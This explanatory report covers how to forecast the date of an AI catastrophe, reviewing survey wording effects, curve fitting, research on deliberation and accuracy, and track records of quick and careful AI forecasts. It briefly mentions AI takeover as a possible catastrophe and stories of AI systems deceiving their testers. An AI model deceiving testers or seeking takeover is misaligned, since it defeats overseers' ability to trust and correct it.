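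People who quote the survey can also choose the date they prefer. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited it and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. Sarma and colleagues do mention the 69-year gap as evidence of how much wording matters, but they say the earlier date is for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is close to the definition in Müller and Bostrom's older survey. If the earlier date were for this much lower bar, a long gap would be unsurprising.

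Adamczewski combines the two questions with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that this is an improvement, and a date halfway between two conflicting answers could easily be worse than one of them. He also reports a wide spread of opinion, with the middle half of the researchers giving chances from 1% to 60% for 2048. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the 2024 survey, has "sooner than we thought" in its subtitle, so these dates are probably later than researchers would give now.

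A forecaster can make the same kind of comparison by describing one catastrophe in two ways and estimating dates for each. The first description could be general, such as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The second could be that one of several specific events has killed that many people, such as an engineered pandemic, a war that AI starts or an AI takeover. If the dates differ by decades, either the descriptions don't mean the same thing or the forecaster hasn't settled on a view.

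### Fitting a curve to three answers

Survey researchers need a full curve for each respondent before they can combine people who named years with people who named probabilities. They have mostly used the gamma curve, which has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two of a person's points but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that most of the fits to the 2023 answers were acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor.

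One respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. The fitting had cut the chance that the event would take longer or never happen from 10% to 0.02%.

The cause was how the researchers measured fit. They chose the curve that minimized the squared differences between its probabilities and the stated ones. By that measure, turning 90% into 99.98% is about as bad as turning 50% into 60%, because both are off by about ten percentage points. When the curve couldn't match all three points, it tended to match two closely and miss the 10% or 90% point by a wide margin.

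Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. If *p* is a stated probability and *q* is the curve's probability for the same date, the loss is

−[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)],

added up over the three points. It is lowest when *q* equals *p*, and it rises steeply when *q* gets close to 0% or 100% and *p* does not. Measured from that lowest value, the penalty for turning 90% into 99.98% is about 26 times the penalty for turning 50% into 60%.

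Even with a better penalty, a gamma curve can't pass through three arbitrary points, so Adamczewski uses flexible curves that match every stated point and stay smooth in between. He developed these curves and they are part of a paid product, so he has an interest in their success, though he published the fitted curves. Neither change made much difference to the survey's combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were adequate.

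The lesson matters more for one person's forecast, because a bad fit isn't averaged with better ones. Assuming a constant hazard rate between the dates gives a crude but flexible curve. It has corners, but it passes through all three dates and needs only a calculator. Before relying on a smooth curve from any software, a forecaster should check that its probabilities at the original dates are still close to 10%, 50% and 90%.

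### Comparing the forecast with ordinary risks

A percentage chance of the world ending is hard to judge without something familiar to compare it with. Forecasters could compare it with their own chance of dying from other causes.

In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), Jeff Kaufman, who is building an early warning system for engineered pandemics, explained why his household gave away 81% of its income in 2025. His predictions for 2028 included a chance of about 10% that things would go so badly that neither he nor his readers would be alive for his next update. He added, "Don't put a lot of weight on these numbers!"

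A reader thought 10% was far too high and put the figure below 1%. The reader noted that 99.3% of American men who turn 40 live to 42, so 10% would mean that AI made up about 95% of Kaufman's risk of dying in those two years. Ordinary causes add up to 0.7%, which puts AI's share at about 93% (10 ÷ 10.7). Kaufman replied that AI's share was probably more than 95% for him, since he takes no drugs and doesn't drive much, and that the risk was worth taking seriously.

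The reader then asked how Kaufman spread his risk estimate over later years, and described their own view as shares of the total risk by 2040, whatever that total was. Kaufman put his total at 25% and gave his figures "very off the cuff". The table applies the reader's shares to the same 25% and counts the hazard rates from mid-2026.

| By the middle of | Kaufman: chance so far | Kaufman: hazard rate since the previous date | Reader: chance so far | Reader: hazard rate since the previous date |
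|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 5.3% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| 2030 | 20% | 5.9% | 1.25% | 0.5% |
| 2032 | 22% | 1.3% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 2035 | 24% | 0.9% | 15% | 3.7% |
| 2040 | 25% | 0.3% | 25% | 2.5% |

So two people who agree on the total can disagree about the next two years by a factor of 40. Kaufman put the danger early because he thinks much of it lies in futures where AI moves too fast for society to build defences. That supports a falling hazard rate, but not obviously one that drops by more than three quarters in the middle of 2030. He might have smoothed the rates if he had seen them.

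Comparing a forecast with ordinary deaths can't refute it, because mortality tables describe a world in which no AI catastrophe has happened, but it can make forecasters notice what they have claimed. Someone who gives a 10% chance of dying from AI within two years, and is surprised to learn that this is far higher than their combined risk from heart disease, cancer and car crashes, probably didn't mean 10%. Kaufman wasn't surprised. He was already spending his savings on donations and had decided to stop paying into his retirement accounts. His actions show that he means what he says about the danger, but not that he is right.

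If the catastrophe would not kill everyone, the comparison also has to account for the share of people it would kill. The forecaster in the worked example gave a 2% chance that by 2030 AI would cause a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If such a disaster killed a fifth of all people at random, one person's risk of dying in it would be 0.4% over the three years. A 40-year-old American man's ordinary risk of dying over the same period is about 1%.

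## How much accuracy more thought adds

Arithmetic can show that three dates conflict, but consistent dates can still be badly wrong. Nobody has tested whether another hour, or another month, would make a twenty-minute forecast of an AI catastrophe more accurate, but researchers have tested the effect of more thought on judgments about trivia, sports, first impressions and world politics.

Some of these studies were experiments that controlled how long or in what way people thought. Others compared how much effort volunteers chose to make with their results. The experiments are better evidence of the effect of thinking, because volunteers who think the longest may also be cleverer or know more. But the experiments that varied thinking time gave people minutes at most, while the volunteers worked for months.

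### Minutes instead of seconds

For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues asked more than 800 people how likely various claims were to be true, collecting quick and slow judgments to train computer programs. Some claims compared quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and people had to estimate without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds to give a first answer, then could revise it during another 60 seconds and again during another 180. Other claims came from American politicians and journalists. People could research these online, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

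Many first answers were 50%, and people moved towards "true" or "false" as they got more time. Those who were confident at the start changed their answers least. The slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped.

Even the slow answers weren't very good. The researchers scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. The slow answers scored 0.216 for the quantities and 0.242 for the political claims, while always saying 50% would score 0.25.

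Yet after as much as four minutes of thought, people had become much surer than they should have been. If *p* is the stated probability, a well-calibrated person's expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which equals 0.25 − (*p* − 0.5)². For the quantities, (*p* − 0.5)² averaged 0.138, about what it would be if everyone had said either 13% or 87%. Well-calibrated people with that much confidence would have scored 0.25 − 0.138 = 0.112.

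The experiment is a weak test of how much time matters. Everyone gave a quick answer first, so their slower answers may have stayed close to it. People could also stop early, and some "slow" answers may have taken less than 30 seconds. Evans and colleagues think the tasks were part of the problem, and recommend tasks where a little more work reliably makes the answer slightly better.

It also shows little about weeks of thought. A forecast made in four minutes is still a quick take, so the experiment compares quick takes with even quicker ones. A 40-hour week is more than 500 times as long as people had for the quantities. In four minutes people can mostly rearrange what they already know. In a week they can read, talk to someone who disagrees, or build a model and discover that it fails on past data. The gain from this could be much larger than the gain from a few more minutes. It could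 also be close to nothing, because the date of a catastrophe can't be looked up like the weight of a blue whale, and what remains uncertain may be something nobody can find out yet.

Rushing seems to reduce accuracy more than extra thought improves it. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (2020) describes an experiment in which some people had to think fast about judgment and decision-making problems and others had to think slowly. The researchers found clear evidence that fast thinking made answers worse, but only equivocal evidence that slow thinking made them better than usual, and the benefit was small. The gap between the two groups was about as large as the gap between people one point apart on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Someone who spends twenty minutes choosing the three dates has probably avoided most of the harm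 from rushing.

Very slow forecasts can be poor too. Moritz, Siemsen and Kremer (2014), in *Judgmental forecasting*, had people predict how a series of numbers would continue, as managers do when they forecast demand. Errors were larger when people decided very fast or very slowly. Carlson School's *Cognitive Reflection and Forecasting* (2014), a summary from the business school where Siemsen taught, attributes the slow errors to overthinking. But confusion about a series may cause both the delay and the error. Changing how fast people worked could improve their forecasts, which is stronger evidence that speed itself affects accuracy. The best speed for forecasting demand is unlikely to be the best one for forecasting a catastrophe, though.

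*Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate* (2026) analyses 21,739 judgments by 380 users of a quiz app. In the experiment, users watched short videos in which strangers introduced themselves, then guessed facts related to the strangers' personalities. The researchers told each user to rely on intuition in some rounds and to deliberate in others. Users preferred intuition, but they were equally accurate either way.

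A short video contains limited information about a person, and most people have practiced judging strangers all their lives. Thinking longer about the same video gives them no new information. The same may be true of a forecaster who spends another twenty minutes thinking about the same few articles on AI. But forecasters have had no comparable practice at predicting AI catastrophes, so their first guesses deserve less trust than first impressions of people.

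### Effort and skill in forecasting tournaments

The largest body of evidence about careful forecasting comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between two dates. The volunteers could change their forecasts as often as they liked until a question closed.

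The project scored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for all the possible answers to a question. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance of happening, and so a 25% chance of not happening, scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it happens.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed the first two years, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. Their average score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gives every possible answer the same probability. Differences in skill also lasted, as the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed remained more than half a standard deviation apart on the remaining questions.

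People who spent longer on a question before forecasting tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in time account for about 9% of the variation in accuracy (0.30²). Accuracy had a stronger correlation with the number of forecasts people made per question, at 0.49, which accounts for about 24%. Controlling for intelligence, political knowledge, training, teamwork and the other measures of effort reduced the correlation for time to 0.13, but the correlation for number of forecasts only to 0.45.

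One reason for the drop is that the project had randomly assigned some people to teams. Team members spent longer on each question and were more accurate, but they also shared news and criticized each other's reasoning, so some of the apparent benefit of time probably came from teamwork. How long people spent is also unclear. The article's text gives the average as 3.6 minutes and its table gives 3.6 seconds, and in both cases the researchers converted the times to logarithms before averaging them.

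Diligence and skill are hard to separate in these data because the volunteers chose how hard to work and were paid the same however accurate they were. People who already knew a lot about politics may have enjoyed the questions more and so spent longer on them, or people who worked hard may have learned more about politics by doing so. Mellers and colleagues consider both explanations plausible. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated more strongly with accuracy in the first 50 questions (0.22) than in the last 50 (0.10), which suggests that practice can partly make up for lower ability.

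Updating a forecast is also different from thinking harder about it. Someone who revises a forecast after two months has two more months of news and is closer to the event. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts, the benefit of updating disappeared. That result is more relevant to someone who publishes three dates once and never updates them.

### What small updates reveal

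*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used data from all four years of the tournament to measure separately how often people changed their forecasts and by how much. The main sample was 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions, half of which lasted less than 81 days. On average they made two forecasts per question, and a typical change was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, whom the project selected from the top 2% each year, made about five forecasts per question, with a typical change of 11 points.

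| Pattern of updating | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

Frequent updating and small updates helped for different reasons. People who updated often made first forecasts that were no better than anyone else's, but their last forecasts were much more accurate. They logged in more often and opened more news stories, so their advantage seems to come from effort. People who made small changes were already more accurate in their first forecasts. They showed no sign of working harder, but they did better on tests of abstract reasoning.

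Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller changes made the scores as much as 4% worse, while changes 20% to 30% larger made them about 0.3% better. The best forecasters made small changes because their first forecasts needed little correction, so their success doesn't mean that other forecasters should force themselves to make small changes.

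Returning to a question and entering the same number again didn't improve accuracy either. On average, 19% of a person's forecasts repeated their previous one, and people who did this more often were slightly less accurate.

The tournament also tested whether training improves forecasts. Each year the project randomly assigned about half of the participants to roughly an hour of training. The training covered how to find a group of similar past events and work out the base rate (how often the event in question happened in that group), how to combine estimates from different sources, and how to adjust forecasts when news arrived. It improved accuracy by about 8% to 10% over each nine- or ten-month season.

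The training was assigned at random, so the trained group can't have done better just because its members were keener. An hour spent learning a method therefore improved forecasts on dozens of questions. The gain may be smaller for long-range forecasts about AI.

### How much of the advantage is steadiness

In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues asked what makes superforecasters more accurate. They divided forecasting errors into three parts and illustrated them with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and the forecaster estimates the chance that both tosses come up heads. With no other information, the right answer is 25%.

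A forecaster estimating the chance that two coin tosses both land heads should say 50% after learning that the first was heads and 0% after learning that it was tails. These forecasts vary because the forecaster has useful information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time has a bias, and will say 36% when 25% is right, erring in the same direction in every game. If a forecaster hears about a toss of some other coin and mistakes it for the first toss, the forecasts will again jump between 0% and 50%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the result.

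The researchers estimated each part from forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. On an error scale where always saying 50% scores 0.25, untrained people working alone scored 0.19 and superforecasters 0.08. Compared with the untrained group, superforecasters' lower noise reduced expected error by 23.5%, their lower bias by 15.0%, and their additional information by 8.1%. So about half of their advantage came from steadier judgment, and only about a sixth from knowing more.

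Superforecasters were chosen for their good scores and then worked together in teams, so this comparison isn't an experiment. People with very erratic judgment were very unlikely to qualify. But the randomized training, which was meant mainly to reduce bias, showed the same pattern. Among people working alone, it cut expected error by 6.2% through less noise, 0.8% through less bias, and not at all through more information.

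Forecasters can check their own dates for noise by forecasting again on another day. If someone's median is 2042 on Monday and 2055 on Friday, and nothing relevant has happened in between, the 13-year difference is noise. It may depend on which article they read last. Readers who see only one quick forecast can't detect this.

Noise may not matter as much in forecasts of AI as it did in the study, for two reasons. The study's statistical model counts overconfidence as noise, so "less noise" means both fewer extreme forecasts and fewer random changes. Also, much of the relevant news is already available 30 days before a result. When the event may be decades away, a mistaken belief that most forecasters share could matter far more than random variation, and averaging forecasts or working more carefully wouldn't remove that shared mistake.

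Most groups in the tournament overestimated the probability of changes from the status quo, which happened in only about a fifth of the questions. Superforecasters largely avoided this. The bias is a reason to check whether an early date rests on more than a vivid story, but it is weak evidence about AI catastrophes, since the questions lasted at most 180 days.

### When reasoning makes forecasts worse

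Giving reasons can make a forecast less accurate. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter from a guide to predicting the US college basketball tournament, describes an experiment that the psychologists Halberstadt and Levine published in 1999. Self-described basketball experts predicted the winners of games in the tournament's last-16 round. Those who had to analyse each game and list three reasons for their prediction picked 65.2% of the winners. Those who had to go with their gut feelings and avoid thinking about reasons picked 70.4%.

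Halberstadt and Levine suggest two explanations. Looking for reasons may make people focus on specific facts, such as an injury or a recent upset, and neglect the teams' overall records. Experienced fans may also judge well automatically until analysis interferes, much as thinking about each movement can make it harder to ride a bicycle.

The second explanation hardly applies to an AI catastrophe. Basketball fans have seen the results of hundreds of games, so their gut feelings have had a chance to become accurate. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so forecasters' gut feelings about the date have had no such chance. Those feelings may come mostly from films, friends and recent headlines, and there is no reason to avoid analyzing them.

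When someone forecasts the date of an AI catastrophe, three recent stories about AI systems deceiving their testers can easily outweigh a long record of technologies that took decades to transform society, and so lead to an earlier date. Stories about failed AI products can lead to a later one. In either case, giving more reasons would make the forecast feel better founded without making it more accurate.

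However, the experiment doesn't show that people should stop researching their forecasts, because the first group only analysed what they already had in mind. The betting favourites won 78.1% of the games, so anyone who had looked up the odds and picked the favourites would have beaten both groups. They would have gained 7.7 percentage points over gut feeling, whereas giving reasons lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, or less than half a game in a round of eight.

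People who predict football scores sometimes do worse when they change their minds. *Going with your Gut* (Singleton, Reade and Brown, 2019) studied 150 people who predicted the exact score of all 380 English Premier League matches in one season. They revised only 6.3% of their predictions, or about 3,600. Of the revised predictions, 7.7% were exactly right, but 9.2% would have been if they had kept their first guesses, so they lost about 50 correct scores by revising.

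Because the comparison is between two predictions of the same match by the same person, harder matches or weaker players can't explain the harm. But the players chose when to revise, so the result may not apply to people who were content with their first guesses. Singleton and colleagues found that revisions to the number of goals were generally too large, especially when players raised the number. They speculate that over-analysis may be one reason.

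This seems to contradict the tournament, where people who updated more often did better. The difference may be how much new information people had when they changed their forecasts. Questions about world politics typically stayed open for months, long enough for a lot to happen. People predicting football matches typically revised soon after their first guesses, when they had probably learned little. A forecaster who has just read an important new result should be more willing to change a date than one who has only started to feel uneasy about it.

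### Averaging two guesses of your own

A second guess can still be useful if it is averaged with the first instead of replacing it. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people general knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The gain was larger when people made the second guess three weeks later, perhaps because they remembered less of the first. But it was much smaller than the gain from averaging two people's guesses.

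A simple formula shows why. Suppose that two guesses have the same average squared error, and that *r* is the correlation between their errors. The average squared error of their midpoint, as a share of the error of one guess, is

(1 + *r*)/2.

If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and averaging two guesses halves the squared error. If someone repeats nearly the same mistake, *r* might be 0.9, and averaging cuts it by only 5%. Another person is more likely to make different mistakes, so their guess usually helps more than a second guess from the same person.

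People can make their second guesses more independent of their first. In 2009 the psychologists Herzog and Hertwig tested a method for this by asking people to date historical events, and Boing Boing (2009) describes the instructions. After giving a date, people had to assume it was wrong, think of a few reasons why, work out what those reasons implied, and then give a second date. Averaging the two dates improved accuracy about half as much as averaging the first date with another person's would have. People who simply guessed again gained little from averaging.

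Suppose another person's errors have a correlation of 0.4 with yours. Averaging your guess with theirs would cut the squared error by 30%. Averaging it with your own second guess would help about half as much, cutting the squared error by about 15%, which is worth five minutes' work. The cut could be smaller for forecasts of AI, because both of your guesses depend on the same beliefs about how AI will develop.

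The forecaster in the earlier example, who gave a median of 2042 for a catastrophe if one ever happens, could try this a few days later. Assuming that 2042 is wrong, they might think of electricity shortages and governments reacting strongly to a small disaster. Both suggest a later date, so their second guess might be 2056, and the average would be 2049. If their best reasons had pointed to faster progress, the second guess should have been earlier than 2042.

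Averaging two guesses won't correct overprecision, because averaging the two early dates and the two late dates gives a range about as wide as the original ones. In the guesstimation experiment described earlier, asking people why their first answer might be wrong hardly changed how often their ranges contained the true answer. If the two guesses are far apart, that is a reason to widen the range.

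A friend's independent guess is better still. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues found that taking a simple average of different people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. It adds little information and can't correct an error that everyone makes.

### How to spend an extra hour

Looking for base rates has the best evidence behind it, because it was a central part of the training that improved accuracy in a randomized experiment. The training taught several things at once, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from base rates alone. For an AI catastrophe, the difficulty is deciding which past events are similar enough to count. No technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity within five years. If industrial technology had carried a constant 1.2% chance of doing so each year, the chance of 250 years without such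 a disaster would be about 5% (0.988²⁵⁰). The absence of such a disaster is therefore evidence against a yearly risk that high for technology in general, but it is much weaker evidence about AI, which could be more dangerous than any earlier technology.

Base rates are easier to find for parts of the forecast than for the whole. A forecaster who expects a treaty to delay AI by decades can check how long earlier arms treaties took to negotiate and how often countries broke them. One who expects AI to spread through the economy within two years can check how long electricity or the internet took. These comparisons may be poor, but they give the forecaster a starting point that doesn't depend on the latest news.

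Looking things up helps most when the source contains information the forecaster lacks, as the betting odds did for the basketball fans. Searching isn't enough by itself. People in Evans and colleagues' experiment could search for evidence about the political claims, but even their slow answers were barely more accurate than answering 50% every time. An hour spent checking the assumption that most affects the dates will probably improve the forecast more than an hour of general reading about AI.

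A second guess takes the least effort, just a few minutes on another day. The evidence that it improves accuracy includes an experiment on guessing dates, although the dates were in the past.

Other kinds of thinking mainly make people more confident. One is listing reasons for a date already chosen, especially if every reason comes from memory. Adding detail to a scenario can have the same effect, and Hu and Simmons found that filling in probability bins can too. If a forecaster spends an hour and ends with the same dates but more confidence, and no new fact or argument justifies that confidence, the forecast deserves no more trust than a quick guess.

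## Quick and careful forecasts of AI compared

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether taking more care improves forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to spend either twenty minutes or several weeks on a forecast, then wait to see who was right. The nearest evidence comes from forecasts of AI progress whose outcomes are now known. Long projects to estimate the risk of catastrophe can't be scored yet, but they show whether more work changes people's minds.

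### Rushed forecasts on an expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of AI disasters, given earlier, came from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* reports that the panel began in June 2025 and surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers takes about 15 minutes. Both surveys cover many questions, so the best-known expert forecasts about AI are mostly fairly quick answers.

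Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and calls his forecasts there "formal (if rushed)". In October 2026 he compared five of them with what had happened.

| Question | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
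| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic |

Todd counts the first two forecasts as misses, both of them much too slow, and the last three as inside his intervals. Two of the three hits are provisional, since the forecasts for task length and revenue run to the end of 2026. Five forecasts are also weak evidence about calibration. If these were 80% intervals, a well-calibrated person would get three or fewer hits about a quarter of the time, and more often if one surprise in AI progress could make several forecasts miss at once.

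His more careful work gives a better comparison. In March 2025 he had published a long article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. It included figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if current trends continued. He now judges about three of those to be on track and three or four to be too slow. So his researched article and his rushed answers did about equally well, and they erred in the same direction. (The figures in the article weren't formal forecasts, and the two sets covered different things.)

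Todd blames two mistakes. AI had improved faster since 2024, but he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, which continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb very quickly once it starts to move. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. He might have caught the second mistake by studying past scores for an hour, but more thought would not have prevented the first, because in early 2025 nobody could be sure which trend would last.

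### Who was too slow

Todd also compared groups of forecasters. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. He suggests that anyone who assumed that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

The size of the errors varied. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. The panel made a much larger error on mathematics. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would have nearly solved FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

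In this ranking, superforecasters, who earned the title through years of patient updating, did worse than company leaders, who often make their predictions in interviews. But the leaders can see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones. They are also usually optimistic and benefit when others expect rapid progress, so their success over 18 months could partly be luck, because progress was fast in that period. Knowledge of AI seems to have mattered more than care during those months, although no one has separated the effects of the two.

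Forecasters did better on AI's effects on society. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A catastrophe would also be an effect on society, so the panel's underestimate of how fast AI would progress in mathematics doesn't by itself justify moving every catastrophe date earlier by the same proportion.

### A famous problem solved 28 years early

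The worst miss was on open problems in mathematics. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when AI will be able to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which a mathematics institute offered a million dollars each. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date in the 2023 survey was 27 years away, or about 2050. In the December 2024 survey, the median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

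*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes OpenAI's announcement on September 8, 2026 that AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. As many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it together, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing. Todd writes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

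A forecast whose median turns out to be 28 years late may still be a good one if it gave early dates a reasonable chance. These researchers probably gave early dates very little chance. With a constant hazard rate, a median in 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution within 21 months of the survey, and a 10th percentile date in the middle of 2029. The solution came almost three years before that 10th percentile date.

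People who spent longer on the question did only somewhat better. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. This was an easier test than solving a problem outright, and the experts answered at least six months later, so the extra half hour may not have caused any of the difference. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

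New evidence helped more than extra time did. In May 2026 AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician writes that he would have recommended the disproof to a leading journal without hesitation. He bet that AI mathematics was not about to plateau and that AI would soon solve many more problems that could not be dismissed as easy. He was right within four months. He had just studied the best example yet of what AI could do, an advantage that the researchers surveyed in 2024 lacked.

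### An intuitive forecast for 2023 to 2026

Some quick forecasts have held up well. In October 2023, someone working in field robotics posted *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* on LessWrong, calling the predictions "mostly intuitive" guesses made after a few days' thought and no serious research. The writer made them to choose projects for the next few years and put each at about 40% to 70% likely. Eight are specific enough to check against what AI companies later released.

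| Prediction | Did it happen on time? |
|---|---|
| 2023: a freely available model about as good as GPT-3.5 | Yes, Mistral's Mixtral in December |
| 2024: GPT-5 or an equivalent, as big a jump as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | No, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| 2024: a freely available model as good as the original GPT-4 | Yes, Meta's Llama 3.1 in July |
| 2024: AI agents that can usefully fill in forms and look things up | Partly, since early versions made many mistakes |
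| 2024: a leading model that retrains itself daily on its own conversations | No |
| 2025: AI that can write basic apps and fix most simple bugs | Yes |
| 2026: realistic video clips of under a minute, made without human help | Yes, by 2025 |
| 2026: progress appears to speed up again | Yes |

Five of the eight predictions came true on time, and one partly did. Each was given a 40% to 70% chance, so between three and six should have come true, and the stated probabilities look about right. The errors were in both directions, as GPT-5 came later than predicted and realistic video came earlier.

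This score is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the guesses extended trends that were already obvious in 2023, and a different choice of eight guesses could have produced a different score. Many of the others are too vague to check. One reader asked whether "competitive to ChatGPT" meant the version based on GPT-3.5 or the one based on GPT-4, which matters a great deal for a prediction about the end of 2023.

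The robotics worker also gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2029, with superintelligence very shortly afterwards. In the same month, AI Impacts was collecting answers for a survey that forecast AI able to do every task in 2047. Neither date has come, but the AI Futures Project's detailed models now give a date earlier than 2029. If the models are right, the robotics worker's guess was much better than the survey's forecast, though both were made quickly.

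### Three revisions of a careful model

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are among the most careful in the field. It publishes a mathematical model, explains the inputs and revises the results every few months. Its main milestone in early 2026 was the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
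|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both medians moved roughly two years earlier in about eight months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. The forecasting model relied on METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and that length had kept growing fast with newer systems. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one, because a new model from Anthropic had impressed him.

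By August the group had changed the method as well. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any does. They added a method based on company revenue and another, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is the present speedup, *U* the speedup that an Automated Coder would provide and *d* the time in which *u* − 1 doubles, the waiting time is

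*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo used a present speedup of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The formula gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. (His final median was earlier because it came from the full model and his other judgments.)

The formula is exact, but its inputs are partly guesses. A METR study had found speedups between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. If the other inputs stay the same, a present speedup of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and a speedup of 4 moves it to September 2027. Kokotajlo's choice of 2 therefore involved the same kind of judgment as a quick take, though readers can see where he made it.

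The three forecasters also disagreed when using the same model. In August, Kokotajlo's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Their 10th percentile dates were five months apart, and their 90th percentile dates were about forty years apart. All of these forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible.

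The group found it somewhat encouraging that all three of its methods gave similar dates. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic described a speedup that even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance. Agreement between the methods had not prevented this surprise, perhaps because the same people chose the inputs for all of them.

In their response, published on November 10, Lifland and colleagues shifted their focus to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the report, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Now everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would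 arrive before 2028.

The group hurried to publish this revision because of the urgency, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also reran the old model using only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. The result is hard to classify as either a quick take or a considered forecast, because the group spent only days on it but had years of work to build on.

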